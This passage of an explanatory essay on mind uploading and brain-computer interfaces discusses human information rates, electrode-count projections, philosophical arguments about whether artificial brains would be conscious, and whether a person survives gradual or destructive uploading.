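where $N$ is the number of squares on a grid, and $C$ and $W$ are the correct and wrong selections made in time $t$. With 900 squares, one correct selection a second scores 9.8 bits a second. But the computer chooses which square to highlight, so the score reflects how well someone can point and says little about how fast they think. Scores also depend on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse reached only about 5 to 6 bits a second.

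### Replies to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and help them recover when they trip, and that including these would give a vastly higher rate. But he agreed that conscious tasks, the ones that matter for working with AI, use very little information.

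Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, defends fast interfaces for another reason. He leads Paradromics, which sells high bandwidth, so he has an interest in the answer. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, even with only 14 joint groups, ten positions for each and ten updates a second:

$$14\times\log_2 10\times10\approx465.$$

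Someone with an artificial body would want to feel and control it in this much detail, and someone who has lost their sight wants to see their children's faces, not just hear them described. Angle also notes that an interface has to record far more data than it sends, as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short number plate. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't support Musk's argument. Angle concedes that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

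The most serious gap in the estimate is that every measurement comes from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, acknowledges that the brain might contain a faster, unmeasured stream of plans or meanings, but doubts that it could be orders of magnitude faster. Human thought developed to control a body that moves at a certain speed, and much of the complexity of behaviour comes from practised movements, the senses and the surroundings. A pianist can decide what to play with a few choices a second because years of training have made the finger movements automatic.

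Jiang also distinguishes what a machine can decode from what a person means to say. The brain prepares words that it then discards, and reacts to things the person would rather keep private. An implant with more electrodes would pick up more of this activity, but the person would still have to choose what to express. This is why Kunz's participants needed a password. Jiang expects real gains from software that predicts the intended words, which can reduce the number of choices, but confirming its guesses also takes attention.

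Writing to the brain would meet similar limits. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, but he doubts it could install a skill such as playing the piano, because one pianist's pattern of brain activity would have to fit another person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience.

### From a thousand electrodes to every neuron

Some visions of merging require access to most or all of the brain. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If electrode counts follow the same trend, and one electrode is enough for each neuron, going from 1,000 electrodes to 86 billion would take

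$$\log_2\frac{8.6\times10^{10}}{10^{3}}\approx26.4\ \text{doublings},\qquad 26.4\times7\approx185\ \text{years}.$$

Companies hope to go much faster. In 2025 Neuralink set a target of more than 25,000 electrodes per implant by 2028, up from about 1,000 in 2024. To meet it, the number of electrodes would have to double about every ten months, and at that pace reaching 86 billion would take about 23 years. But a few early doublings are weak evidence that the pace would last for 26, because the design would run out of room. Neuralink puts 16 electrodes on each thread, so 86 billion would need 5.4 billion threads. If each thread were 5 micrometres thick, 20 micrometres wide and 5 millimetres long inside the brain, the threads would fill 2.7 litres, more than twice the volume of the brain.

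A change of method could break the trend. Optical methods can already record far more neurons than electrodes can, though with the drawbacks described earlier. Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound and engineered molecules to reach many neurons without wires. Science Corporation is working on a device that carries living neurons, whose fibres would grow into the brain and form synapses there. In a 2024 preprint from the company, some mice learned to respond when light activated such neurons. If the approach works in people, each device could make far more connections than it has electrodes, but biologists would have to control where the fibres grow.

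Merging with AI may need far fewer connections than one per neuron. Cochlear implants work with about 20 electrodes and speech decoders with a few hundred, because the brain does the remaining processing. The 185-year estimate is for reading every neuron, so a useful link with AI could come much sooner. The person using it would still make only a few choices a second.

### The slow part of a joined mind

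Suppose that a person and an AI work on a task together, and that the person's share would take a fraction $h$ of the time if the person did everything. If the AI does its share $s$ times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}.$$

With $h$ at 10 percent and an AI a thousand times as fast, the pair works 9.9 times as fast as the person would alone. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise this only to ten. For the pair to go faster, the person has to think faster or leave more decisions to the AI. A better connection does neither, so it helps little unless the person spends much of their time typing and reading.

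Extra channels might not help either, because people think consciously about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence, although examining them in parallel would be a great advantage. They expect machines eventually to work in environments built for thousands of bits a second, which would be too fast for humans.

Those who favour merging can reply that this wrongly excludes the artificial part from the person. The neurologist Steven Novella argues in *The Future of the Mind* (2025) that an artificial extension could work like a third hemisphere. He says each half of the brain can support consciousness by itself, but the two are so strongly connected that they act as one mind. He expects an artificial part with equally strong connections to join them and, after years of use, become part of the person. The fast thinking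 would then be the person's own. If the artificial part were powerful enough, the person might hardly notice the death of the biological halves.

People can come to feel that a robotic hand with a sense of touch belongs to them, which Novella finds encouraging. But feeling that one owns a hand is very different from sharing a train of thought, and no experiment has added a part to a human mind that shares in its thinking. The comparison with the brain's hemispheres also sets a high standard, because about 200 million fibres connect them, nearly 200,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. If the number of electrodes doubled every seven years, it would take more than 120 years to reach 200 million.

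The two hemispheres also develop together and work at the same speed. An artificial part that was a thousand times as fast would either waste its speed waiting for the rest of the brain or do most of its thinking without it. In the second case, it would be hard to tell a person with an enlarged mind from a person attached to an AI that makes most of the decisions. Either way, the artificial part would have to be able to think before anyone could gain much by joining it, so this kind of merging cannot come before advanced AI.

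## Whether an artificial brain would be conscious

The artificial extension that Novella imagines would join a brain that is already conscious, whereas an emulation, or a brain made entirely of artificial neurons, would have no living tissue. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a stone. Nobody can measure this directly. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist, told the McGovern Institute that no existing theory is complete enough to make such a measurement trustworthy, and that a theory that worked for human brains might still fail for machines. Philosophers therefore argue mostly from thought experiments, especially the replacement of a brain one neuron at a time.

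### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Computational functionalists claim more specifically that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Biological theorists think that only living tissue, or something very like it, can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody can explain how silicon could produce consciousness, but he says the same is true of neurons, and he knows of no principled difference between the two.

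*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) states the view as the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience. A system's functional organisation consists of the number of its parts, the number of states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. This is close to the earlier definition of emulation, in which a model follows the brain's own rules apart from a relabelling of states. The systems must be compared in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably enough. If the principle is true, a sufficiently faithful emulation of a conscious person is conscious.

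One strange consequence of the principle is that the population of China would have a group mind if its people were organised to play the roles of a brain's neurons. Ned Block, who proposed this example, found this bizarre. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that 10¹¹ neurons produce a mind, and yet they do. He accepts that an unconscious duplicate of a person is logically possible, but claims that the laws of nature rule it out. He offers two thought experiments as evidence for this claim, though not as proof.

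Others had used similar cases before Chalmers. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing a person's neurons, as an objection to John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The person would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view the words would eventually stop meaning anything to them. In Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists separate a brain's neurons and use devices to make each one fire in its usual pattern. The neurons no longer affect each other, so they lack the organisation that Chalmers thinks matters. In Moravec's thought experiment, the surgical patient can press a button to switch a patch of brain between living tissue and simulation, to check that nothing feels different.

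### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers's first argument begins by supposing that he is wrong:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with exactly the same functional organisation as a man called Dave, feels nothing.
2. In principle, surgeons could turn Dave into a copy of Robot by replacing one neuron at a time. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so nothing Dave says or does changes.
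3. Dave's experience is vivid at the start and gone at the end, so it must either disappear at a single step or fade over many.
4. It is very unlikely to disappear at a single step. One neuron would then switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If it fades, someone partway along the series, called Joe, watches a basketball game and has only a faint pink experience of the bright red uniforms. Joe still says, and judges, that the red is vivid. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels.
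6. A being like Joe is also very unlikely, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but so do their abilities. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, which looks like a real case of Joe's mistake. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as Dave.

### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from Dave's. In his second argument, Chalmers supposes that Dave sees an apple as red while Robot, his silicon duplicate, sees it as blue. Between them is a series of systems in which 10 percent of Dave's brain is silicon, then 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts.

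Suppose surgeons install that tenth in Dave's head as a backup circuit, with a switch between the neurons and the silicon. Each time someone flips it, Dave's experience of the apple changes between red and blue. But the two circuits do the same job, so Dave has no tendency to flinch or to say that anything is odd. He would look straight at the apple and not notice his experience changing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake. He adds that the molecules in living neurons change constantly, so if material details mattered, everyone's experience might already be changing in this way.

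The argument does not rule out tiny changes, such as a shift between two shades of dark red that nobody could tell apart. It also does not apply to systems that run at different speeds, because a circuit running at the wrong speed would not work with the rest of the brain. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change experience, but the case for consciousness in an emulation running at 1/120 of real speed would depend on his being right. Chalmers originally considered this argument the stronger of his two, but he has since come to prefer the first, according to Mogensen (2025) in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

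### Could someone be that wrong?

Searle accepted that experience might fade during the replacement, but he imagined that the patient would know. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the doctors hold up a red object, and the patient, who is going blind, wants to cry out but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. The patient's experience shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same.

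Chalmers replies that no part of the brain could be panicking. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would in the ordinary brain of someone watching a basketball game, and Searle would not want to attribute the panic to the silicon. This is a good answer to Searle's version of the story, but it doesn't rule out that experience shrinks without the patient ever thinking that anything is wrong.

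Several critics think that this quieter case isn't absurd. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain kept receiving exactly the same signals. Block argues that Joe does have a defect, because his way of judging his own experience has completely failed. In Block's view, Chalmers can call it healthy only by assuming that whatever has the right organisation is working properly.

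Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, also cites experiments in which people fail to notice large changes in what they see. The comparison is weak, because people usually miss changes in things they aren't attending to, whereas Dave is staring at the apple. Schwitzgebel's point does not depend on these experiments. Our evidence that rational people judge their experience accurately comes from people with ordinary brains, but Joe's brain is half silicon, and the dispute is about whether silicon preserves the connection between experience and judgement. Anyone who distrusts Robot's claim to be conscious needs a reason to trust Joe's, since the same organisation produces both. The argument therefore shows that biological theorists must accept an odd kind of error, but it can't rule that error out.

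Mogensen tries to avoid even that drawback by supposing that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, in the way that water is H₂O. On this view, the pattern keeps its shape as chips replace neurons, so a fainter pattern never takes its place. But it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because no exact number of chips turns a brain into something else. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so he has no pink experience to misdescribe.

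This is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to think that experience has to be brain activity. It also depends on experience being a brain-wide pattern, while some neuroscientists think more local activity is enough. A patient would find little comfort in it, because there would be no fact about whether someone chatting normally to their surgeon felt anything.

### Could anything replace a neuron exactly?

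In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a chip could respond just as a neuron does. Cao argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that a neuron has to do a great deal. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an impractical number of points. A neuron also changes itself as it works, and those internal changes count as part of its output because they alter how it will respond later.

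Evolution built new functions on top of old ones, so signalling and metabolism became intertwined. Few materials could do all these jobs at once, so on this view nothing much simpler than a neuron could be its functional equivalent. Cao notes that this is compatible with organisational invariance, since the principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation. Chalmers defends the principle in the same way, saying it doesn't apply to silicon if silicon can't duplicate a neuron. This defence makes the principle much less useful to anyone considering an artificial brain.

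Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, develops Cao's objection and doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. He argues that functional similarity is a matter of degree. After a chip replaces a neuron, a signal might arrive a millisecond late, or two processes might be slightly less synchronised. As chips replaced more neurons, these small differences would accumulate, both inside the system and in its behaviour. He concludes that we have no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

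Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a duplicate only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change through their own activity, so comparing single operations misses effects that build up over time. He is right that matching a neuron's response once proves little, because errors shared by every chip could build up, as in the earlier example of synapses drifting by 1 percent a day.

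But imperfect chips do not make Joe's case any more plausible. If a person's judgements after the replacement were almost exactly what they would have been without it, but their experience had nearly gone, they would be almost as badly mistaken as Joe. Godfrey-Smith's objection supports the modest conclusion that experience might change somewhat as function changes. To show that experience would disappear, a critic needs a reason to think that consciousness depends on the missing details.

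How much the objection matters in practice also depends on whether the artificial neurons are in a chip inside the skull or an emulation in a data centre. Block has suggested that some of the ways neurons influence each other may be impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, which would be a serious problem for the chip. An emulation in a data centre has more room and can run slowly, so it could include the spread of nitric oxide if modellers knew the rules governing it and had enough computing power. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* argues that energy requirements also count against functionalism. An emulation would use far more power than a brain, but it could still have the organisation that functionalism requires.

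### Consciousness and living matter

Godfrey-Smith thinks that felt experience depends on both the connections between individual cells and electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. In fruit flies, rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second seem to track attention. In one experiment, researchers showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger one. After the researchers activated a circuit in the flies' brains to associate the smaller object with reward, the rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker.

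A machine might have such rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith thinks its hardware would have to produce them physically, and a software model of them would not count. Block has asked him why the flicker of electric lights, which might disturb these rhythms, has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) connects consciousness to life through biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He adapts the term from Searle. Seth argues that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Many of these predictions are about the body's internal condition and help keep the body alive. He thinks emotions and moods arise from them.

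Seth then points out that even single cells work to stay alive, continually rebuilding their own parts. Some spikes seem to protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a spike can help maintain the cell as well as carry a signal. He sees no clean division in the brain like the one between software and hardware, and therefore no reason to assume that the brain's program could run without the living cells.

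John Searle compares simulating a brain to simulating a rainstorm, which does not make the computer wet. David Chalmers agrees about rain but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on what a system is made of and others only on how it is organised, and neither example shows which kind consciousness is.

Seth's account makes it plausible that human feeling depends on having a body to keep alive. It gives less reason to think that a system that reproduced all of the body's regulation without any metabolism would feel nothing. He claims that his arguments make functionalism less plausible, not that they refute it, and he acknowledges that the free energy principle, which he uses to connect metabolism with perception, is still disputed. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) argues that biological naturalists do not always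 make clear which property computers lack or why it matters.

Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many theories can link consciousness closely to biology and still leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. Seth's theory does not require carbon, so an artificial neuron that maintained and rebuilt itself might qualify as living. None of the devices described earlier does anything like this.

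### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, rejects functionalism without requiring life. It identifies consciousness with the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system, and it measures how far the whole is more than its parts with a quantity called Φ (phi). The full calculation is complicated, but a simplified version compares how much the whole system's state reveals about its next state with how much the separate parts reveal about theirs:

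$$\varphi=\min_{\text{divisions}}\Big[I(X_t;X_{t+1})-\sum_k I(M^k_t;M^k_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $X$ is the whole system, the $M^k$ are the parts it divides into, and $I$ is the information, in bits, that one state carries about the next.

In a system of two switches, each is equally likely to be on or off. If each switch copies the other's last state, the state of the pair determines its next state, which is 2 bits of information. The state of one switch alone gives no information about its own next state, so $\varphi$ is $2-(0+0)=2$. If each switch copies its own last state instead, the pair still gives 2 bits, but each switch alone gives 1 bit, so $\varphi$ is $2-(1+1)=0$.

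An ordinary computer could imitate the first pair perfectly by storing two numbers and swapping them. But its two memory cells do not act on each other, because a processor reads and rewrites them both. The theory applies to that circuitry, not to the program. In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, analysed a simple computer that simulated another small system exactly. By the theory's measures, the computer would not have the same experience as the system it simulated, whatever that system was.

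The same reasoning applies to an emulation in a data centre, where each chip would use the same circuits to update millions of simulated neurons. Under the theory, such an emulation would have almost no consciousness, however closely its behaviour matched a person's, but a machine with a separate physical part for every neuron, connected as the neurons are, might be as conscious as a brain.

This conclusion is clear, but the theory behind it is contentious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, simple array of logic gates could have far more Φ than a brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that even a simple grid could be conscious. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, and other researchers criticised the letter as unfair. Nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain. Even the worm's 302 neurons can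 be divided into two groups in $2^{301}-1$, or about $4\times10^{90}$, ways, and the full calculation involves much more than comparing these divisions.

### Schneider's chip test

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed an experiment to investigate this question. Surgeons would replace a part of the brain that supports consciousness with a chip while the patient is awake, and ask whether anything has changed. If the patient reports losing part of their experience, such as half of the visual field, engineers would try a better chip. If every design fails, silicon may be the wrong material. If the patient reports no loss, Schneider would take this as evidence that the chip can support consciousness.

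The trouble is that a perfect chip guarantees the report. Let $R$ be a report that nothing has changed, $C$ the case in which experience survives, and $\bar C$ the case in which it does not. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\bar C\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid\bar C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)}.$$

If the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the old tissue would have sent, the patient says the same thing in both cases. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the patient's report doesn't change the odds. Chalmers describes a similar experiment with his switch and says performing it is pointless because the result is certain in advance. He still thinks the result would be hard to dispute, but it would persuade only someone who already trusted reports from a partly silicon brain.

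A report of loss is also hard to interpret. It shows that the chip was an imperfect replacement, because it changed the signals reaching the parts of the brain that produce speech. The fault might lie in the chip's material or only in its design. The test could still help engineers learn which details of a neuron's behaviour a chip must reproduce for people to keep reporting normal experience. Cochlear implants replace cells in the ear, and the cortex still does the hearing, so they don't provide an early result.

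Chalmers expects that once people had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved normally, most would stop doubting that they were conscious, and denying it would come to seem like a prejudice. He may well be right about how people would react, but a patient who behaved normally and felt nothing would convince them just as easily.

### How each route fares

| View | Software copy on ordinary computers | Brain of artificial neurons | Brain renewed with living tissue |
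|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's functionalism | Conscious, if detailed enough | Conscious, if the parts work closely enough like neurons | Conscious |
| Searle | Not conscious merely because it runs the right program | Uncertain; experience could fade while behaviour continues | Conscious |
| Godfrey-Smith | Not on present-day hardware | Possible, if the devices also produce the brain's large-scale rhythms | Conscious |
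| Seth's biological naturalism | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless the devices are in some sense alive | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Possible, if the physical connections match the brain's | Conscious |

Cao is missing from the table because her argument concerns whether artificial parts could reproduce the brain's organisation, and she takes no position on whether that organisation would be enough for consciousness.

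Under every view, new living tissue would support consciousness if it develops normal activity and connects properly to the rest of the brain. Hébert's patients would therefore be the most certain to go on having experiences, but they might have trouble keeping their memories because the new tissue copies nothing from the old. A software copy could preserve memories in detail, but it would be conscious only if functionalism is true.

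Whether a patient with artificial neurons would stay conscious can depend on where the processing happens, in the skull or on an outside computer. A functionalist would see no important difference. Under integrated information theory, a patient whose processing moved to a conventional computer would probably lose most of their consciousness, while one with separate, physically connected devices might keep it, even though both could say exactly the same things. It would be similarly hard to tell whether an external AI joined to a living brain by an implant felt anything, since the person would stay conscious either way.

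Partial replacement is less risky on most biological views, because much of the living brain remains. Godfrey-Smith takes seriously the possibility that a mixture of neurons and artificial parts would be conscious if it contained enough living neurons. Nobody knows how many would be enough, and which regions survived might matter more than the total number. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, so a patient who replaced only the cerebellum would lose most of their neurons but might put little of their experience at risk.

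## Whether the person would survive the change

The discussion from here on assumes that the upload or artificial brain is conscious. It might still be a new person who remembers a life that somebody else lived. Chalmers illustrates this by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The two are exactly alike (qualitatively identical) but are not one and the same person (numerically identical). Survival seems to require numerical identity, and copying a brain's organisation can't guarantee that.

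### What makes someone the same person

On psychological accounts, a later person is you if their memories, beliefs, intentions and character descend from yours in the right way. Direct memory alone can't be the test. In 1785 Thomas Reid described a brave officer who remembers being flogged as a boy, and an old general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten being the boy. Modern versions therefore require only an overlapping chain of connections. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* distinguishes a narrow version, which requires the same brain to carry the chain throughout, from a wide version, which accepts any cause and so could include a scanner and a computer.

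On biological accounts, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal lives. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that a material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as our bodies nearly do, but never all at once. A scan extracts information and leaves the organism where it was. No computer could once have been a microscopic embryo or a three-pound brain.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put each half of a patient's brain into a new body, and both people wake up with the patient's memories and character. The patient can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. But if only one transplant had worked, the patient would have survived, and the success of the second doesn't make the outcome as bad as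 death. Parfit concluded that we should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, whatever causes it.

The accounts give different answers in the three cases that matter here.

| Account | Destructive scan | Scan that leaves the original alive | Gradual replacement inside the skull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, any cause | Survives as the upload | Disputed, because there are two candidates | Survives |
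| Psychological, same brain | Dies | Survives in the old body only | Survives if it remains the same brain throughout |
| Biological | Dies | Survives in the old body only | Survives while the rest of the body lives |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues in both | What matters continues |

On the standard version of the biological view, an animal can outlive its brain tissue, so a patient whose brain was gradually replaced with an artificial one would still be the same animal. If someone later moved that artificial brain into a robot, the patient would stay with the body.

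### When the original is still there

Chalmers bases his argument for pessimism about survival on a scan that leaves the original person unharmed. Suppose technicians uploaded Dave yesterday and he then went home. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer.

1. In this non-destructive case, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the body survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
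3. So destructive uploading does not preserve Dave.

Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, which supports the first premise. The second premise is plausible because the computer runs the same program whatever happens to the body.

A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise. On this view, Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. A drawback is that Dave's survival then depends on something that makes no difference to DigiDave. Other psychological theorists say that continuity preserves a person only if it does not branch. Olson finds this worse because it implies that a painless scan would end your existence if someone used it to create a conscious upload, even though your body walked out of the clinic unharmed. Someone could be doing this to you now without you or anyone else noticing.

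The first premise has opponents too. Michael Cerullo proposed in 2015 that a person continues wherever their psychological structure does, even in several branches at once. Keith Wiley, writing for Carboncopies, defends this branching identity against the assumption that the stream of consciousness stays in the old brain while an unrelated one starts in the computer. Taken literally, the proposal leads to a contradiction. If the biological Dave and the digital Dave are both the original Dave, they are the same person, yet one can be asleep while the other is awake. William Bauer replied in 2017 that Cerullo had not justified the theory and that it handles branching no better than Parfit's account.

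A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute compares uploading to the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which it says happens to about one in 200 embryos. Neither twin is the same individual as the original embryo, since one twin can die while the other lives, but it would be odd to say simply that the embryo died. An embryo has no plans or memories to lose, so the comparison helps more with the logic of splitting than with whether anyone should accept it for themselves.

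Another way to allow branching is to treat a person as something like a novel, which exists in every printed copy. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, and that the leading theories of personal identity assume it is not. Olson accepts that the idea would solve the branching problem but can't take it seriously, because abstract patterns never change, while people wake up, fall asleep and learn things. If a defender answers that the copies change, then the copies are the ones thinking, and Dave still has to ask which of them he is.

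Olson suggests that the best defence of uploading may be to treat people as stretched out in time, so that yesterday's Dave is one part of the whole Dave. David Lewis used this idea in 1976 to explain splitting. Two people can share their early parts, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, so BioDave and DigiDave both existed before the scan. This removes the contradiction, but it means that two people were sitting in Dave's chair. It also makes survival suspiciously easy to describe, because if any collection of parts forms an object, then there is an object made of you until midnight and your laptop afterwards. Defenders still have to explain why a person could be an object whose earlier parts are a human being and whose later parts are in a computer.

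Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is Parfit's, that Dave survives as both resulting people without being identical to either. He admits that this leaves unclear which of them would own Dave's house.

### From gradual to instant

Chalmers's case for optimism starts with slow replacement. Surgeons exchange 1 percent of Dave's brain for equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. If Dave₀ is the man before the first operation and Daveₙ the result after *n* months, then

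$$\text{Dave}_0=\text{Dave}_1=\dots=\text{Dave}_{100}.$$

Someone who denies that Dave survives the whole series of steps could say that one of them killed him. But each step could be as small as a single neuron, and people survive losing neurons every day. Someone could also say that Dave survives each step to a high degree but the whole series only to a low degree. Chalmers replies that, in that case, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be gradually killing us too.

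He strengthens the case by keeping Dave awake. Replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt consciousness, so it continues from moment to moment, and therefore through the whole process. Dave has a single stream of consciousness throughout, which is enough for him to survive. He then imagines speeding up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, every neuron is replaced at once, which is instant destructive uploading.

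Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages affect whether the person survives. The ship of Theseus remains the same ship while carpenters replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers is not sure the comparison applies to people, because what counts as the same ship seems partly a matter of convention, but Dave's survival does not. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

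An unbroken stream of consciousness may be enough for survival, but it can't be necessary. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, points to medical cases that seem to destroy the stream. In some aortic operations, for example, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients later wake up as themselves. Such cases answer the objection that a person couldn't survive instant uploading because it would break the stream. They don't show that the person would survive, because the surgical patients wake up with the same brain.

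Some critics reject both kinds of uploading. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected in 2012 that a person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between, and they later argued that gradual uploading faces the same difficulties. Massimo Pigliucci, replying to Chalmers in 2014, doubted that a computer could be conscious, because he considers consciousness a biological process. He added that even a successful upload would be a copy, so anyone who chose destructive uploading would in effect be committing suicide.

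### Is it a mistake to prefer the slow route?

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to think, as many people do, that they could survive gradual replacement but that a scan would produce "just a copy". They compare procedures that produce artificial brains identical down to the last atom. As an intermediate case, they imagine instantaneous replacement, in which artificial neurons learn to match the living ones beside them, then all take over at once when someone flips a master switch.

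Scan-and-copy differs from replacing neurons in place mainly in distance, because the new brain might be across the room. But even an artificial neuron that touches the old one has its centre 10 to 100 micrometres away, and the cell's function moves there without passing through the space between. The jump that troubled Corabi and Schneider therefore happens in every kind of replacement. If a person can survive a jump of micrometres but not one of metres, there must be either an exact distance at which survival ends or a range of distances in which the result is, say, 30 percent the old person and 70 percent a new one. Wiley and Koene find both absurd when the resulting brains are identical down to the atom.

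They also add up the small jumps, which total hundreds or thousands of kilometres for a whole brain. This is a poor argument, because when a million people each take one step, the crowd hasn't moved a million steps. The reasoning about cut-offs doesn't depend on it.

They then apply the same reasoning to speed. They argue that there is no plausible rate at which replacing one more neuron a second turns survival into death, so slow replacement, instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy must all succeed or all fail. Critics can object that similar reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Their reply is that everyone agrees a grain is not a heap, whereas the dispute here is over whether the two ends of the range differ at all. That reply is fair, but it only prevents critics from assuming a difference. Failing to find an exact boundary is no evidence that the ends are the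 same, since a grain differs from a heap even though we can't find an exact boundary between them.

Weber thinks gradual replacement differs from instantaneous replacement. A tree can renew its cells over the years and remain the same tree, but if every cell were swapped in an instant, we would say that a new tree had replaced the old one. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier state brings about its later state. During gradual replacement, the established parts of the brain are the main cause of its next state, and new parts become established over time. After an instantaneous swap, parts that have never belonged to the working brain produce its entire next state.

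Weber also objects that Wiley and Koene put too much weight on the identical result. A perfect duplicate of your future self with no causal link to you would not be you, so identity must depend partly on history. Wiley and Koene can accept this, because in all their cases the old brain determines what the new one is like. They and Weber disagree about which kind of causal link survival requires. Weber's evidence comes mostly from trees, cars and statues, and it supports his conclusion only if people persist in the same way as those things.

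### From one neuron a day to the whole brain in a second

Weber's proposal is precise enough to test at different speeds. In his toy model, an object has $N$ parts, $r$ of them change in each unit of time, and a new part takes a time $T$ to become established. The share of established parts is then

$$C=1-\frac{rT}{N}.$$

With 100 parts and a $T$ of three, replacing one part at a time gives a $C$ of 97 percent, replacing five gives 85 percent, and replacing ten gives 70 percent. If the whole replacement takes a time $D$, then $C=1-T/D$, which is zero when the whole replacement takes only as long as a new part needs to settle in.

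For a brain, the result depends on $T$, the time an artificial neuron takes to become established. Weber counts the neuron as established once it is actively involved in the brain's work. $T$ is around a second if firing once is enough, but could be a day or more if the synapses around the neuron have to adjust in lasting ways.

| Time to replace the brain | Neurons a second | Established parts if $T$ is one second | Established parts if $T$ is one day |
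|---|---|---|---|
| 235 million years | One a day | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 20 years | 136 | Almost 100% | 99.99% |
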